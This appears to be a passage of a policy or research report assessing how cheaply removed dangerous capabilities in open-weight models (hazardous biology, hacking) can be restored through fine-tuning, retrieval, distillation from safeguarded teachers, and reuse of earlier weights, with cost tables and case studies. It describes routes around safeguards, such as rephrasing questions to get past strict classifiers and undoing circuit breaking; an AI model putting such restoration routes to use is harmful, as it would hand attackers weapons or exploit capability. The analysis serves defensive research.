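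It isn't clear why suppression works so much better during pretraining than after it, or whether the trend continues in larger models. Restoration still takes very little compute. By the 6ND rule, training on 2.09 million tokens takes about half a minute on a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Measured on medical exam questions rather than medical papers, the advantage over token filtering disappeared by the end of a longer attack.

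### From chess to dangerous subjects

The attack by O'Brien and colleagues is the result hardest to reconcile with easy relearning. Training a filtered model on about 300 million tokens of biology papers did not bring it up to the level of the unfiltered one. Marosi and Antal note that this was only 0.055% of the model's pretraining tokens, whereas their Rust model received up to 13%. That difference explains little, because the Rust model, with 7 billion parameters, had trained on only about 4 billion tokens. Its 13% came to 500 million tokens, and just 0.2% of that text was Rust. The biology attack used far more text on its subject, and its model had over a hundred times as much pretraining, which should have made relearning easier according to the cost relation.

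Whether restoration gets cheaper as models improve may depend partly on the breadth of the subject. Answering check in chess is a single rule, and the test of capitals had 102 possible answers, but hazardous biology involves thousands of separate facts, many of which a model cannot infer from the rest of its training. The false-rule experiments suggest that general progress in models helps much less with material of that kind, though nobody has tested this on a dangerous subject.

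The chess and web-text experiments also provided unusually good conditions for relearning. In the cases that needed the least training, the model got back all the withheld examples, mixed into the kind of text it was already training on. An attacker with a tenth of the material would do worse, since only 5 of 13 attempts succeeded with that amount. The models were also still in the middle of pretraining, while a released model has usually finished pretraining and been fine-tuned. Marosi and Antal cite earlier work in which longer pretraining made models respond less well to fine-tuning, the reverse of what they found for withheld skills.

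Much more capable models could also help attackers. Rathi and Radford warn that beyond some model size, filtering may stop becoming more effective and start becoming less so, if large models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip past the filter or from a handful in the prompt.

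## Can a model use what it was never taught if someone supplies it?

An attacker can also supply the missing information to a filtered model through retrieval, without changing its weights. This works well for published facts and costs almost nothing. It is less reliable for long procedures, and it can't replace hands-on laboratory practice.

Retrieval takes little compute because it requires only a forward pass over the supplied text and no training. A model with 6.9 billion parameters needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations to process a 10,000-token paper, or about a third of a second at the chip speed assumed earlier. One fine-tuning attack by O'Brien and colleagues used as much compute as processing about 120,000 such papers.

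Some methods use more computation to process the supplied text. Ctx2Skill, for example, has the model practise on the material before it answers. *Ask Before You Answer* (2026) reports that the method used 2.4 to 3.1 million tokens per task in tests. For the same 6.9-billion-parameter model, the computation would cost only about 12 cents per task at $4 per GPU-hour, though the real bill would be higher because chips generate text less efficiently than they process it.

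Retrieval also needs much less material than fine-tuning. An attacker may need thousands of documents to train a subject into the weights, but a single paper can be enough for the model to answer a question.

### The open-book test

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered models could use hazardous biology they had not learned. They took 1,000 abstracts from the collection of papers used in their fine-tuning attack and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write a multiple-choice question about each. They asked for questions that experts could answer from memory and that non-experts would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. They then tested the models both with and without the abstracts.

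When given the abstracts, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to understand text about them. But the questions were easy by design, and each came with the text that answered it, so the test doesn't show that a filtered model could find the right paper or plan an experiment from several papers.

Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of hazardous text, helped a lot. Filtered models with this defence often failed to give the right answer even when it was in the text supplied to them. But no model withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with the supplied abstracts. This fits the earlier finding that even fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undoes circuit breaking, which would let a filtered model process hazardous text normally again. An attacker may therefore not need any hazardous material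 to remove this defence.

### Facts, procedures and hands-on skill

A group at Google DeepMind had argued a year earlier that this problem affects every form of removal. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, use the title word for putting removed or never-learned knowledge back through the prompt. If M is the original model, M̂ the model after unlearning and X̂ the removed material, their claim is that some prompt exists for which:

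M̂(prompt + X̂) ≈ M(X̂)

"UnUnlearning" divides knowledge into axioms, which are basic facts, and theorems, which a model can derive from them. In its example, a cat is an animal with certain ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big striped cat, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. A developer can delete the concept of a tiger perfectly, but a user can restore it with a one-line definition because the model still knows about cats, size and stripes. Also deleting the concept of stripes would prevent this, but then the model could no longer reason about zebras. Similarly, a model that knows enough chemistry to help with schoolwork may be able to work out something dangerous once a user describes it.

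The argument applies even to a model that never saw the forbidden material, so better unlearning or training-data filtering can't answer it. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs. Such filters are little help with an open-weight model because its users can switch them off.

*UnUnlearning* contains no experiments, and its examples need only a sentence or two of new information. The open-book test supports its claim for single facts. For longer and less familiar material, the best evidence is *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Experts wrote its 1,899 tasks based on material that models were unlikely to have seen, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual for a new product. The one model tested without the material solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With the material, the best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%,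 and the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking solved 17.6%.

GPT-5.1 did about as well at following procedures (23.8%) as at applying new factual knowledge (25.3%), but worse at tasks such as inferring laws from data (18.1%). Most failures came from ignoring or misapplying something in the text, and success rates fell as the input got longer. An attacker therefore can't expect good answers just from pasting in a library. *Ask Before You Answer* reports that a more elaborate method later raised GPT-5.1's score to 28.1%.

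These scores make the models look less capable than they are. An answer counted only if it met every one of its criteria, of which there were 16.6 on average. If a model met each criterion independently with probability q, a success rate of 23.7% would imply:

q = 0.237^(1/16.6) ≈ 0.92

Failures probably cluster, so the true figure may be lower, but many of the failed answers could still have been mostly right. Such answers would be more useful to an attacker if the procedure tolerates mistakes. The models are also about a year old. But they already had considerable general background in law and technology, whereas a model filtered for virology might lack the background to interpret a virology paper.

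Hands-on skill is different because the person has to acquire it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that model the production of a virus. Half had only the internet, and the others also had leading language models with the safety classifiers turned off. Only 5.2% of those with models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, although the group with models got further on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The researchers estimate that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, but the plausible range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so they may not have helped at all.

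Poor lab technique was only part of the problem. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one task, in which participants had to choose DNA fragments and then join them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the group with models as having chosen correctly, and only 12 of them succeeded. But only 29 had used both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% that the original count implies. The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

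Practical skills also vary widely in how long they take to learn. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, estimates that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. It argues that the simplest routes to misuse require only the basic skills. Automation may reduce even that requirement. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into molecular biology experiments. People still had to build the laboratory, prepare the reagents and deal with some breakdowns, and the demonstrations don't show that a novice could use it for anything dangerous.

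### Does the model add anything to the documents?

Retrieval is a threat only if the model can do something with the documents that the attacker couldn't do alone. In a footnote, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al.) suggests that the model's help is likely to be limited in most cases, because if a search tool can find the material, a person can use the same tool directly.

One large comparison gives this objection some support. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with language models as well. The exception was a virology design problem for which every participant received the key paper. Participants scored 0.534 on it with models and 0.582 without, which is no real difference.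 The researchers suspect that supplying the paper left participants with information to read rather than search for.

That is what the footnote would predict, but it is one result, and a weak one. The researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions for this problem, and the models sometimes refused to help. On the other seven sets, people who could search the whole internet still did much worse without a model. Being able to search for information is evidently not the same as having it. (The models in this study had learned biology in training, so the gain doesn't show what a filtered model with a search tool would add.)

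Models working alone also often outscored novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, for example, the best model scored 0.492 and the assisted novices scored 0.253. A system that does the work itself might therefore help more than one that only gives advice.

*Deep Ignorance*'s lead author, Kyle O'Brien, has since abandoned the footnote's reasoning. In autumn 2026 he wrote that he had based his reasoning too heavily on the chatbots of summer 2025, which offered no obvious help to an attacker who already had the relevant material. He knows how to code, he wrote, but still gets enormous help from many Claude agents that run his experiments around the clock. He now worries that the paper made filtering look too good. He thinks a robust defence would have to stop an open-weight model both from learning a dangerous subject and from reasoning about it when the material is in the prompt.

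His point is that agents provide labour as well as information. In a harmless example from economics, *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) describes running a language model on the published data and code for 4,452 articles. The model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices, made a calculation more than ten times faster in 496, and developed a new extension of the analysis in 923. (Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic.) All of this material was already available to any economist, but that clearly didn't mean anyone had the time to do all this work with it.

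This makes the footnote hard to defend as a general rule, but it doesn't show how much a filtered agent would help with the subject it lacks. Current models know programming and economics well, so neither example involves an agent that has to learn its field from the prompt. A direct test would give the same documents to people working alone, with a filtered agent, or with an unfiltered one. If the filtered agent helped nearly as much as the unfiltered one, removing the facts would have achieved little. The developer would then have to remove the general ability to plan, write code and analyse data, which is what most users want the model for.

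### What is still hard to supply

Finding the right material can take far more work than having a model read it, and some of it isn't written down. Jia and colleagues point out that experts could in principle explain many of their judgments but often haven't, so a search tool can't retrieve those explanations.

Other material is available but hard to recognise. In the laboratory trial, 23 people requested the right DNA fragments along with some wrong ones, then used the wrong ones. An attacker with many papers has a similar problem, and a model that never learned the subject may be bad at telling which paper matters or which of two conflicting protocols is correct. The open-book test removed this difficulty by pairing every question with the right abstract.

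Access controls can also make it harder to supply the missing knowledge. Researchers have to apply for access to the collection of biology papers used in *Deep Ignorance*, for example, even though it is only a proxy for hazardous material. A closed-model developer could go further and reserve a database of sensitive material for trusted users. But these controls work only if outsiders can't reconstruct what they protect. Some developers of specialised biological AI tools publish only part of their methods and data, sometimes to prevent misuse. The UK's AI Security Institute has built a test of whether coding agents can recreate such tools from limited public information. In *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), the institute says it expects agents to get better at this, which could make withholding details less effective.

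## Can a stronger model supply what was removed?

An attacker who can't find good material on a removed subject can use distillation, in which a stronger "teacher" model writes the text used to train the stripped "student" model. Enough text for a large attack costs a few thousand dollars at most. In the best-documented experiment, harmless answers from a teacher with safeguards closed 25% to 71% of the gap between an open-weight model and a stronger closed one. But those students were ordinary models with no knowledge removed, so the results are weak evidence about a model that never learned the subject.

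### How the student learns

A teacher can write articles to replace the missing training documents, or answer thousands of questions. It can also show its working, which helps the student learn how to reach an answer as well as what the answer is. The attacker then usually trains the student with the ordinary loss:

L_text = −Σ log p_S(y_t)

Here y_t is the token that the teacher wrote at position t, and p_S is the probability that the student gave it. Someone who has the teacher's weights can also use the probabilities of all the tokens the teacher might have written:

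L_full = Σ_t Σ_v p_T(v) × log(p_T(v) / p_S(v))

The inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and p_T is the teacher's probability for v. Suppose the teacher gives one word a probability of 70% and another 25%. The teacher's text contains only the sampled word, but its probabilities show that both were plausible, so a student trained on the probabilities learns more from each token.

A teacher can relieve the shortage of good training text, which O'Brien and colleagues suspect is the bottleneck. An attacker could also put the teacher's answers in the student's prompt, as a form of retrieval, but would need the teacher for every new question. After distillation, the student runs without the teacher, on a computer that no provider can monitor.

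### Closed, open and earlier teachers

The most capable teachers are usually closed models. Their providers train them to refuse dangerous requests, screen inputs and outputs, and can ban accounts. An attacker has to pay for every token and either get past these safeguards or find a way to train on the answers the safeguards allow.

If the teacher is an open-weight model that still has the capability, no provider monitors its use, and undoing its refusals costs little. But open models trail the best closed ones, so it may be a worse teacher. The attacker also has less reason to distill, because they already have a model with the capability. Distillation makes sense here only if the model that lost the capability is better at something else the attacker needs, such as planning or writing code.

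If the developer once published the model with the capability intact, that earlier version can also serve as the teacher, and anyone who kept a copy still has the capability. The two versions probably divide text into the same tokens, which makes it easy to train the stripped model on the teacher's full probabilities. Training may be unnecessary if the attacker can reuse a recorded change in the weights, as Marosi and Antal did with their chess models. If the developer never published the complete version, an attacker has to reach it through the developer's service or steal it.

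Developers can turn the technique around and make removal last longer by training a new model on an unlearned model's outputs.

### Learning from harmless answers

*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training open-weight models on a safeguarded model's harmless answers could make them better at eight chemical weapons tasks, taken from an earlier study of Anthropic's safeguards. The researchers trained versions of four open-weight models, with 8 to 72 billion parameters, that no longer refused requests. The main training set held 9.7 million tokens of ordinary chemistry from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the researchers had screened out the most dangerous chemicals.

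They measured success as the share of the performance gap that training recovered:

PGR = (m(F) − m(W)) / (m(S) − m(W))

The function m gives a model's score on a task, W is the student before training, F is the student after training, and S is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its safeguards bypassed. If the student scored 1.0 before training and Claude scored 3.0, a recovery of 39% would raise the student's score to about 1.8.

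Another language model scored each answer by comparing it with reference answers. Chemical weapons experts agreed with its preferences 88% of the time, compared with 72% for a rule that always preferred the longer answer. But the scoring model caught only about half of the mistakes the team planted in good answers, so a high score doesn't mean a procedure would work.

Training on the teacher's text recovered 38.8% of the gap for Llama 3.3 70B and 24.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. Training on the student models' own answers, or on 14 million tokens from school and undergraduate chemistry textbooks, improved the models little or made them worse. The teacher's text therefore contributed something that basic public material did not.

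A better teacher model made a large difference. The same Llama model recovered 71.1% of the gap when trained on answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus, with the gap still measured against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On one task it did considerably better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. More data also helped, though some tasks levelled off after about 500 examples while others kept improving up to 10,000.

The safeguards reduced the effect but didn't prevent it. In a separate comparison, training on harmful answers recovered 50.9% of the gap and training on harmless ones recovered 33.7%, so blocking all harmful answers would cut the recovery by about a third. The team also tried a system with unusually strict classifiers, which refused 99.92% of the original harmless questions. They still obtained 4,035 usable answers by asking other questions, and training on these recovered 49.0%, about as much as training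 on answers from an unguarded model (47.2%). To prevent this, the provider would have to refuse many ordinary chemistry questions.

The experiment's main weakness as evidence about restoring removed capabilities is its choice of students. All four had gone through normal pretraining, so the teacher's answers may partly have drawn out chemistry they had already learned. An unlearned model also keeps most of its knowledge in its weights and might respond the same way. A model trained on filtered data would have to learn the subject from the teacher, which probably takes much more text.

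### Extraction on an industrial scale

Disclosures by American developers in 2026 suggest that large companies can obtain a closed model's outputs in large quantities. In February, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The same month, according to the online forum Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs.

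The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, were much larger.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the daily peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | None |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 |
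| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

Anthropic also said that SenseTime had bought transcripts from vendors who logged other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax had set up its own resale service through a shell company. Banning suspicious accounts does little about transcripts that already exist.

Most of these campaigns sought reasoning, coding and agentic skills to build better models. Nobody has accused the companies of trying to restore a capability that another developer removed. Zhipu's campaign comes closest, because Anthropic says the company also sought hacking skills before releasing a new model.

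The accused companies have said little in public. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of the three companies accused in February had responded by the time it published. Anthropic accused Alibaba in June. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reported that Alibaba had not yet answered a request for comment from the Chinese newspaper Global Times. The article also quoted a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who said the allegations were meant to hold back China's technology.

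In July, Michael Kratsios, a White House official, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers replied that there was no evidence that Moonshot had used distillation to make Kimi K3 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

On 8 September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, followed with a formal advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named six companies and said these had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They advised American developers to watch for unusual traffic, share intelligence, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers.

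China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. It described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The foreign ministry also rejected the advisory, but it had not answered the specific claims about each company, and no company was known to have done so either (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026).

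Anthropic based its February attributions on internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. Outsiders can't easily check this evidence, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter. Even if its totals are much too high, restoring a single subject would take far fewer exchanges. Kaunismaa and colleagues' main training set averaged roughly 1,900 tokens per example. At that length, 300 million tokens is about 155,000 exchanges, or about 75 minutes of Alibaba's traffic at its reported peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

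### The price of 300 million tokens

In their $136 attack, O'Brien and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 300 million tokens, half of them repeats. Suppose an attacker wanted the same amount of text from a closed teacher, without repeats. At $25 per million tokens of output, which was Anthropic's list price for Claude Opus 4.5 at its release in November 2025, the text would cost:

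300 × $25 = $7,500

That is about 55 times the cost of training on the text. Training a student with 70 billion parameters at the same efficiency would cost about $1,400, still less than the text. The NSA, CISA and FBI similarly call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

American models resell on China's grey market for about 10% of list price, according to the Korean column *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매* (안, 2026). At that rate, the bill would fall to $750. The resale price may not reflect the cost of providing the service, since Anthropic says that resellers often rely on stolen cards and credentials.

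An attacker who uses an open-weight teacher pays only to rent chips. A teacher with 70 billion parameters needs 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations to generate 300 million tokens, assuming two operations per parameter per token. At the chip speed and rent assumed earlier, this takes 29 hours and costs $117. Generation is usually much slower, and at a tenth of that speed it would cost about $1,200.

| Teacher | Assumptions | Price of 300 million tokens |
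|---|---|---|
| Closed model | List price of $25 per million | $7,500 |
| Closed model, through a reseller | 10% of list price | $750 |
| Open-weight model, 70 billion parameters | A tenth of the usual chip speed | About $1,200 |
| Earlier version, 6.9 billion parameters | A tenth of the usual chip speed | About $115 |

All of these costs are small compared with the $200,000 that Li and colleagues spent on the WMDP questions. A set the size of Kaunismaa and colleagues' would cost about $240 at the list price. It isn't clear whether a teacher model's text is as good as text from experts. If it were, the shortage of data would hardly protect a filtered model. Even real scientific papers did not fully restore the model's knowledge of the subject in O'Brien and colleagues' test, and 300 million tokens from a teacher might do better or worse.

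### What limits the attack

Harmless text helps much less when it comes from another field. Kaunismaa and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on several subjects and measured the effect on the same weapons tasks. Training on the closest harmless branch of chemistry recovered 33.7% of the gap, compared with 16.9% for biology and 11.2% for a more distant branch of chemistry. The answers were similar in length and format, so Llama was not only copying the stronger model's style.

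Anthropic is more pessimistic. It says its own research found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biology or hacking even when the exchanges it was trained on contain little about either, because better reasoning helps with nearly every task. The company gives no figures. The two findings may be compatible, since the campaigns Anthropic describes were up to tens of thousands of times larger than Kaunismaa and colleagues' dataset. Better reasoning could also help an ordinary model use facts it already has, while a filtered model would still lack them.

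The student usually remains weaker than its teacher. Even the 71.1% recovery was measured against an older Claude model, not the one that wrote the answers. But misuse may require only a certain level of skill, and Kaunismaa and colleagues point out that a student can cross a dangerous threshold without catching up to its teacher if the teacher is far above that threshold. Teachers also improve after an open-weight model comes out, so a removal that holds against today's teachers may fail against later ones.

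Mistakes in the teacher's text are another problem. If each procedure has 20 details and the teacher gets each detail right 95% of the time, with independent errors, only about 36% of its procedures contain no error (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Training on many examples may average out random mistakes, but the student will learn any mistake that the teacher makes consistently. An attacker who lacks expertise in the subject is unlikely to notice these mistakes.

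The altered answers that the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend would exploit this weakness, but the agencies warn that the distillers already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. A provider that suspects the wrong customer would also give bad answers to a legitimate user.

Anthropic's other defences include classifiers for detecting extraction, identity checks on suspicious accounts, and summaries in place of the model's full reasoning, which make transcripts less useful for training. These work best against large campaigns with repetitive requests. A few thousand ordinary chemistry questions would be much harder to spot.

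The developer of a stripped open-weight model controls these defences only if it also runs the teacher model. It depends on every other company with a capable model to stop people from using that model to teach the removed subject. Anthropic's account of Zhipu shows how this can fail. Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable, gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to another American company's leading model because Zhipu's employees judged its safeguards to be weaker.

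## Does the balance of costs depend on which capability is removed?

The balance is best for the developer when the capability consists of rare facts. Few documents contain them, and a model that lacks them can still do almost everything its users want. Hacking is close to the opposite extreme because so much of it is ordinary programming. The Chinese company Moonshot AI cut security material from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro in 2026, but the model still solved 81% of the tasks on the company's hacking test.

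### Separating a capability from the rest

A capability is separable if a developer can remove it without removing much else. Separability depends largely on where in the training data the model learns the capability.

| Kind of capability | Harmless example | Where the model learns it | What users lose with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised facts | Which plants an obscure virus infects | A small number of documents | Little outside the subject |
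| Procedures | How to grow a delicate bacterium | Papers and manuals, plus general laboratory knowledge | Help with related laboratory work |
| General skills | Finding the bug in a program | Material all over the corpus | Much of the model's value |
| Reasoning | Working out a missing step from the others | Nearly all of its training | Almost everything |

The American company Thinking Machines applied this idea to biology in July 2026, in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The company argues that much biological knowledge rests on specific findings, such as which reagents and conditions work, and that a model learns these from particular documents instead of inferring them. A developer might therefore be able to withhold these findings without affecting ordinary use. The company calls this an open research question. A capable model might infer what the filter removed, and the line between dangerous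 and ordinary knowledge may be too unclear for a filter to follow.

The first of those doubts gets more serious as models improve. Suppose that growing a certain protein crystal depends on five conditions, each with ten plausible values, and that a filter removed the only paper that gives the right ones. Someone without the paper faces 10⁵, or 100,000, combinations. If a model has enough general chemistry knowledge to narrow each condition to two values, only 2⁵, or 32, combinations are left, and a laboratory could try them all. The right values are still missing from the model, but their absence is no longer much of an obstacle. O'Brien's later worry about agents that reason well is similar.

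The term t in Marosi and Antal's formula for withheld skills is one way to measure separability. It is how much a model learns about a skill from the rest of the corpus, relative to how much it learns from the skill's own examples. For answering check in chess, t was at most about 0.15. A skill with t near 1 would be very hard to remove by filtering, because the rest of the corpus would teach it about as well as its own examples.

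### Viruses missing from biological models

Hazardous biology suits filtering because few documents cover it, less than 1% of those in O'Brien and colleagues' corpus. Filtering is easier still for models trained on genetic or protein sequences. Public databases already record which organism each sequence comes from, so the developer hardly needs a classifier.

In the protein models of Maiwald and colleagues, removing viral proteins from the training data had little effect on predictions for other proteins, changing the error by no more than 0.008 nats at any model size. The researchers also compared the models' rankings of mutation effects with laboratory measurements. Going from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised the correlation for non-viral proteins by about 0.23, with or without the filter. For viral proteins, it rose by 0.196 without the filter and 0.071 with it. The filtered models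 thus got about a third of the improvement on viral proteins without training on any protein labelled as viral, so some of the ability came from the remaining training data.

The drop also varied widely between virus families. In the largest filtered model, the correlation fell by 0.34 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.02 for the family that includes influenza. The unfiltered models predicted retroviruses best, and a filter can only remove what a model would otherwise have learned. A developer who reported only the average for "viral proteins" could give the impression that filtering had weakened the model's predictions for influenza more than it did.

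The best-known filtered model in this field is Evo 2, which was trained to predict DNA sequences. It was the largest fully open biological AI model when it came out in February 2025, according to Arc Institute's *Evo 2: One Year Later*. Its developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi) out of the training data, which still contained about 9 trillion DNA base pairs. *The time window before biological AI spreads* notes that the exclusion made the model worse at predictions about human viruses.

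Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, tried to restore that ability by fine-tuning Evo 2 on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. The model became better at predicting unseen viral sequences. It also did better than a copy fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria, so the gain did not come just from extra training on viral DNA. The researchers then tested whether it could pick out SARS-CoV-2 variants that evade the immune system, though they had not fine-tuned it on any SARS-CoV-2 sequences. It did only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one variant that evades immunity and one that does not, it would rank the evading one higher about 60% of the time.

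Nobody knows how much of the lost ability this represents because, as Maiwald and colleagues point out, there is no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with. Their study did compare filtered models with unfiltered counterparts, and fine-tuning closed the gap for less than $80. At 650 million parameters, closing a gap of 0.36 to 0.44 nats on viral proteins raised the error on other proteins by only 0.011 to 0.026 nats.

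The attack in *Deep Ignorance* did not fully restore the capability, most likely because it used far less text than the filter had removed, whereas Maiwald and colleagues trained their models on the same sequences that had been left out. Well-organised public data helps both sides, because an attacker can use the same labels to find the missing sequences that a developer used to remove them. When a subject is scattered across millions of web pages, it is harder for developers to filter out and for attackers to collect again.

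GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* says that filtering the training data of biological models slows or deters attackers but does not block them when the data is public. It also warns that language models can help people remove these safeguards, which would reduce the skill needed. Some attackers may not have to fine-tune the model. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that filtered models may still hold useful signals about viruses in their activations, and that a simple linear classifier can extract them.

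### Hacking and ordinary programming

A programmer who fixes a crash has to find the input that causes it and trace how the program mishandles that input. Someone writing an exploit does much the same work, then also makes the program run code the attacker chooses. A developer can leave texts about that last step out of the training data, but if they also left out texts about the rest, the model would no longer be good at programming. Marosi and Antal could withhold a single programming language, but exploits don't depend on any one language.

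Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous model, may be weaker evidence than it first seemed that a model can have strong general ability but poor hacking skills. In July 2026 it scored close to the leading American models on popular tests, but a British government test found its hacking skills far behind, The Decoder reported. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, had given it 41 exploit-writing tasks from ExploitBench, according to the evaluation published by NIST, the US standards agency. K3 scored 32% overall and never managed to run its own code, while the leading models did so on about 20 of the tasks, TechInformed reported. But K3 also lagged in mathematics, so it may simply have been weaker than its headline scores suggested, in which case the gap is little evidence about hacking in particular.

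K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, is better evidence because Moonshot compared versions with and without the removal. K3.1 Pro is K3 with far more training after pretraining, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Most of the reported gains come from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards success. According to the fullest summary, Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the model's hacking skills rose steadily as this training grew. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training text and to security exercises among the reinforcement learning tasks. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks. Since these cuts came in the later stages of training, the model may still have learned a good deal about security from K3's pretraining.

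Moonshot then measured the effect with an in-house test built from recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run arbitrary code. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the scores of two other models on the same test.

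| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Further training raised the score by 57.2 points when the security data was kept and by 47.7 points when it was removed, so removing it prevented only about a sixth of the gain. Even that may overstate what Moonshot achieved. All four percentages match a test of 21 tasks, with 7, 19, 17 and 18 solved, though 42 or 63 tasks would also fit. If the test had only 21 tasks, the whole effect is a difference of two tasks and could be due to chance.

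Taken at face value, the scores suggest that hacking is much less separable than anything in the chess experiments. If Moonshot caught all of the security data, Marosi and Antal's formula gives:

t / (1 + t) = (81.0 / 19.0) / (90.5 / 9.5) ≈ 0.45

That makes t about 0.8, more than five times the highest value for the answering check. If the released model had solved one fewer of the 21 tasks, t would still be about 0.5. The comparison is rough because the formula has good support for only two skills, neither of them like this one. But it agrees with the plainer reading of the table, that most of K3.1 Pro's knowledge of exploits came from general coding practice.

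Moonshot had a more modest aim than removing the capability. It told reporters that it did not want its open weights to push the limits of hacking ability (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, Reuters). By its own test, it met that aim relative to DeepSeek's model, since the cuts lowered K3.1 Pro's score from just above DeepSeek's to just below it. Moonshot published the weights in early November (TechNode, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*). Outside evaluators do not appear to have published a hacking test of the released model yet.

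No one has published a restoration attempt either, but there are reasons to expect restoration to be easy for anyone who can train a model of this size. The gap is small, and write-ups of old software flaws are widely available. A computer can also check within seconds whether an exploit worked, so an attacker could get a reliable training signal without hiring experts. In biology, the equivalent check requires a laboratory and days or weeks of work.

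The hardware is the bigger obstacle. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each fill the memory of about 20 141-gigabyte GPUs. Renting those costs $80 an hour at $4 per GPU-hour, and training needs extra memory that would add to this. The expense comes from the model's size, not from the removal. An attacker who finds it too high can use DeepSeek's model, which scored higher than K3.

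### What legitimate users lose

Virus researchers already run into these removals. *Protein Set Transformer*, a paper on a model for studying viruses, lists several. The public server for AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, does not accept certain viral proteins, and the developers of Evo and of the protein model ESM3-open left viruses out of their training data. Another team, in *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses*, says that technical and biosafety problems have held back the use of such models in virology. Both teams trained their own models.

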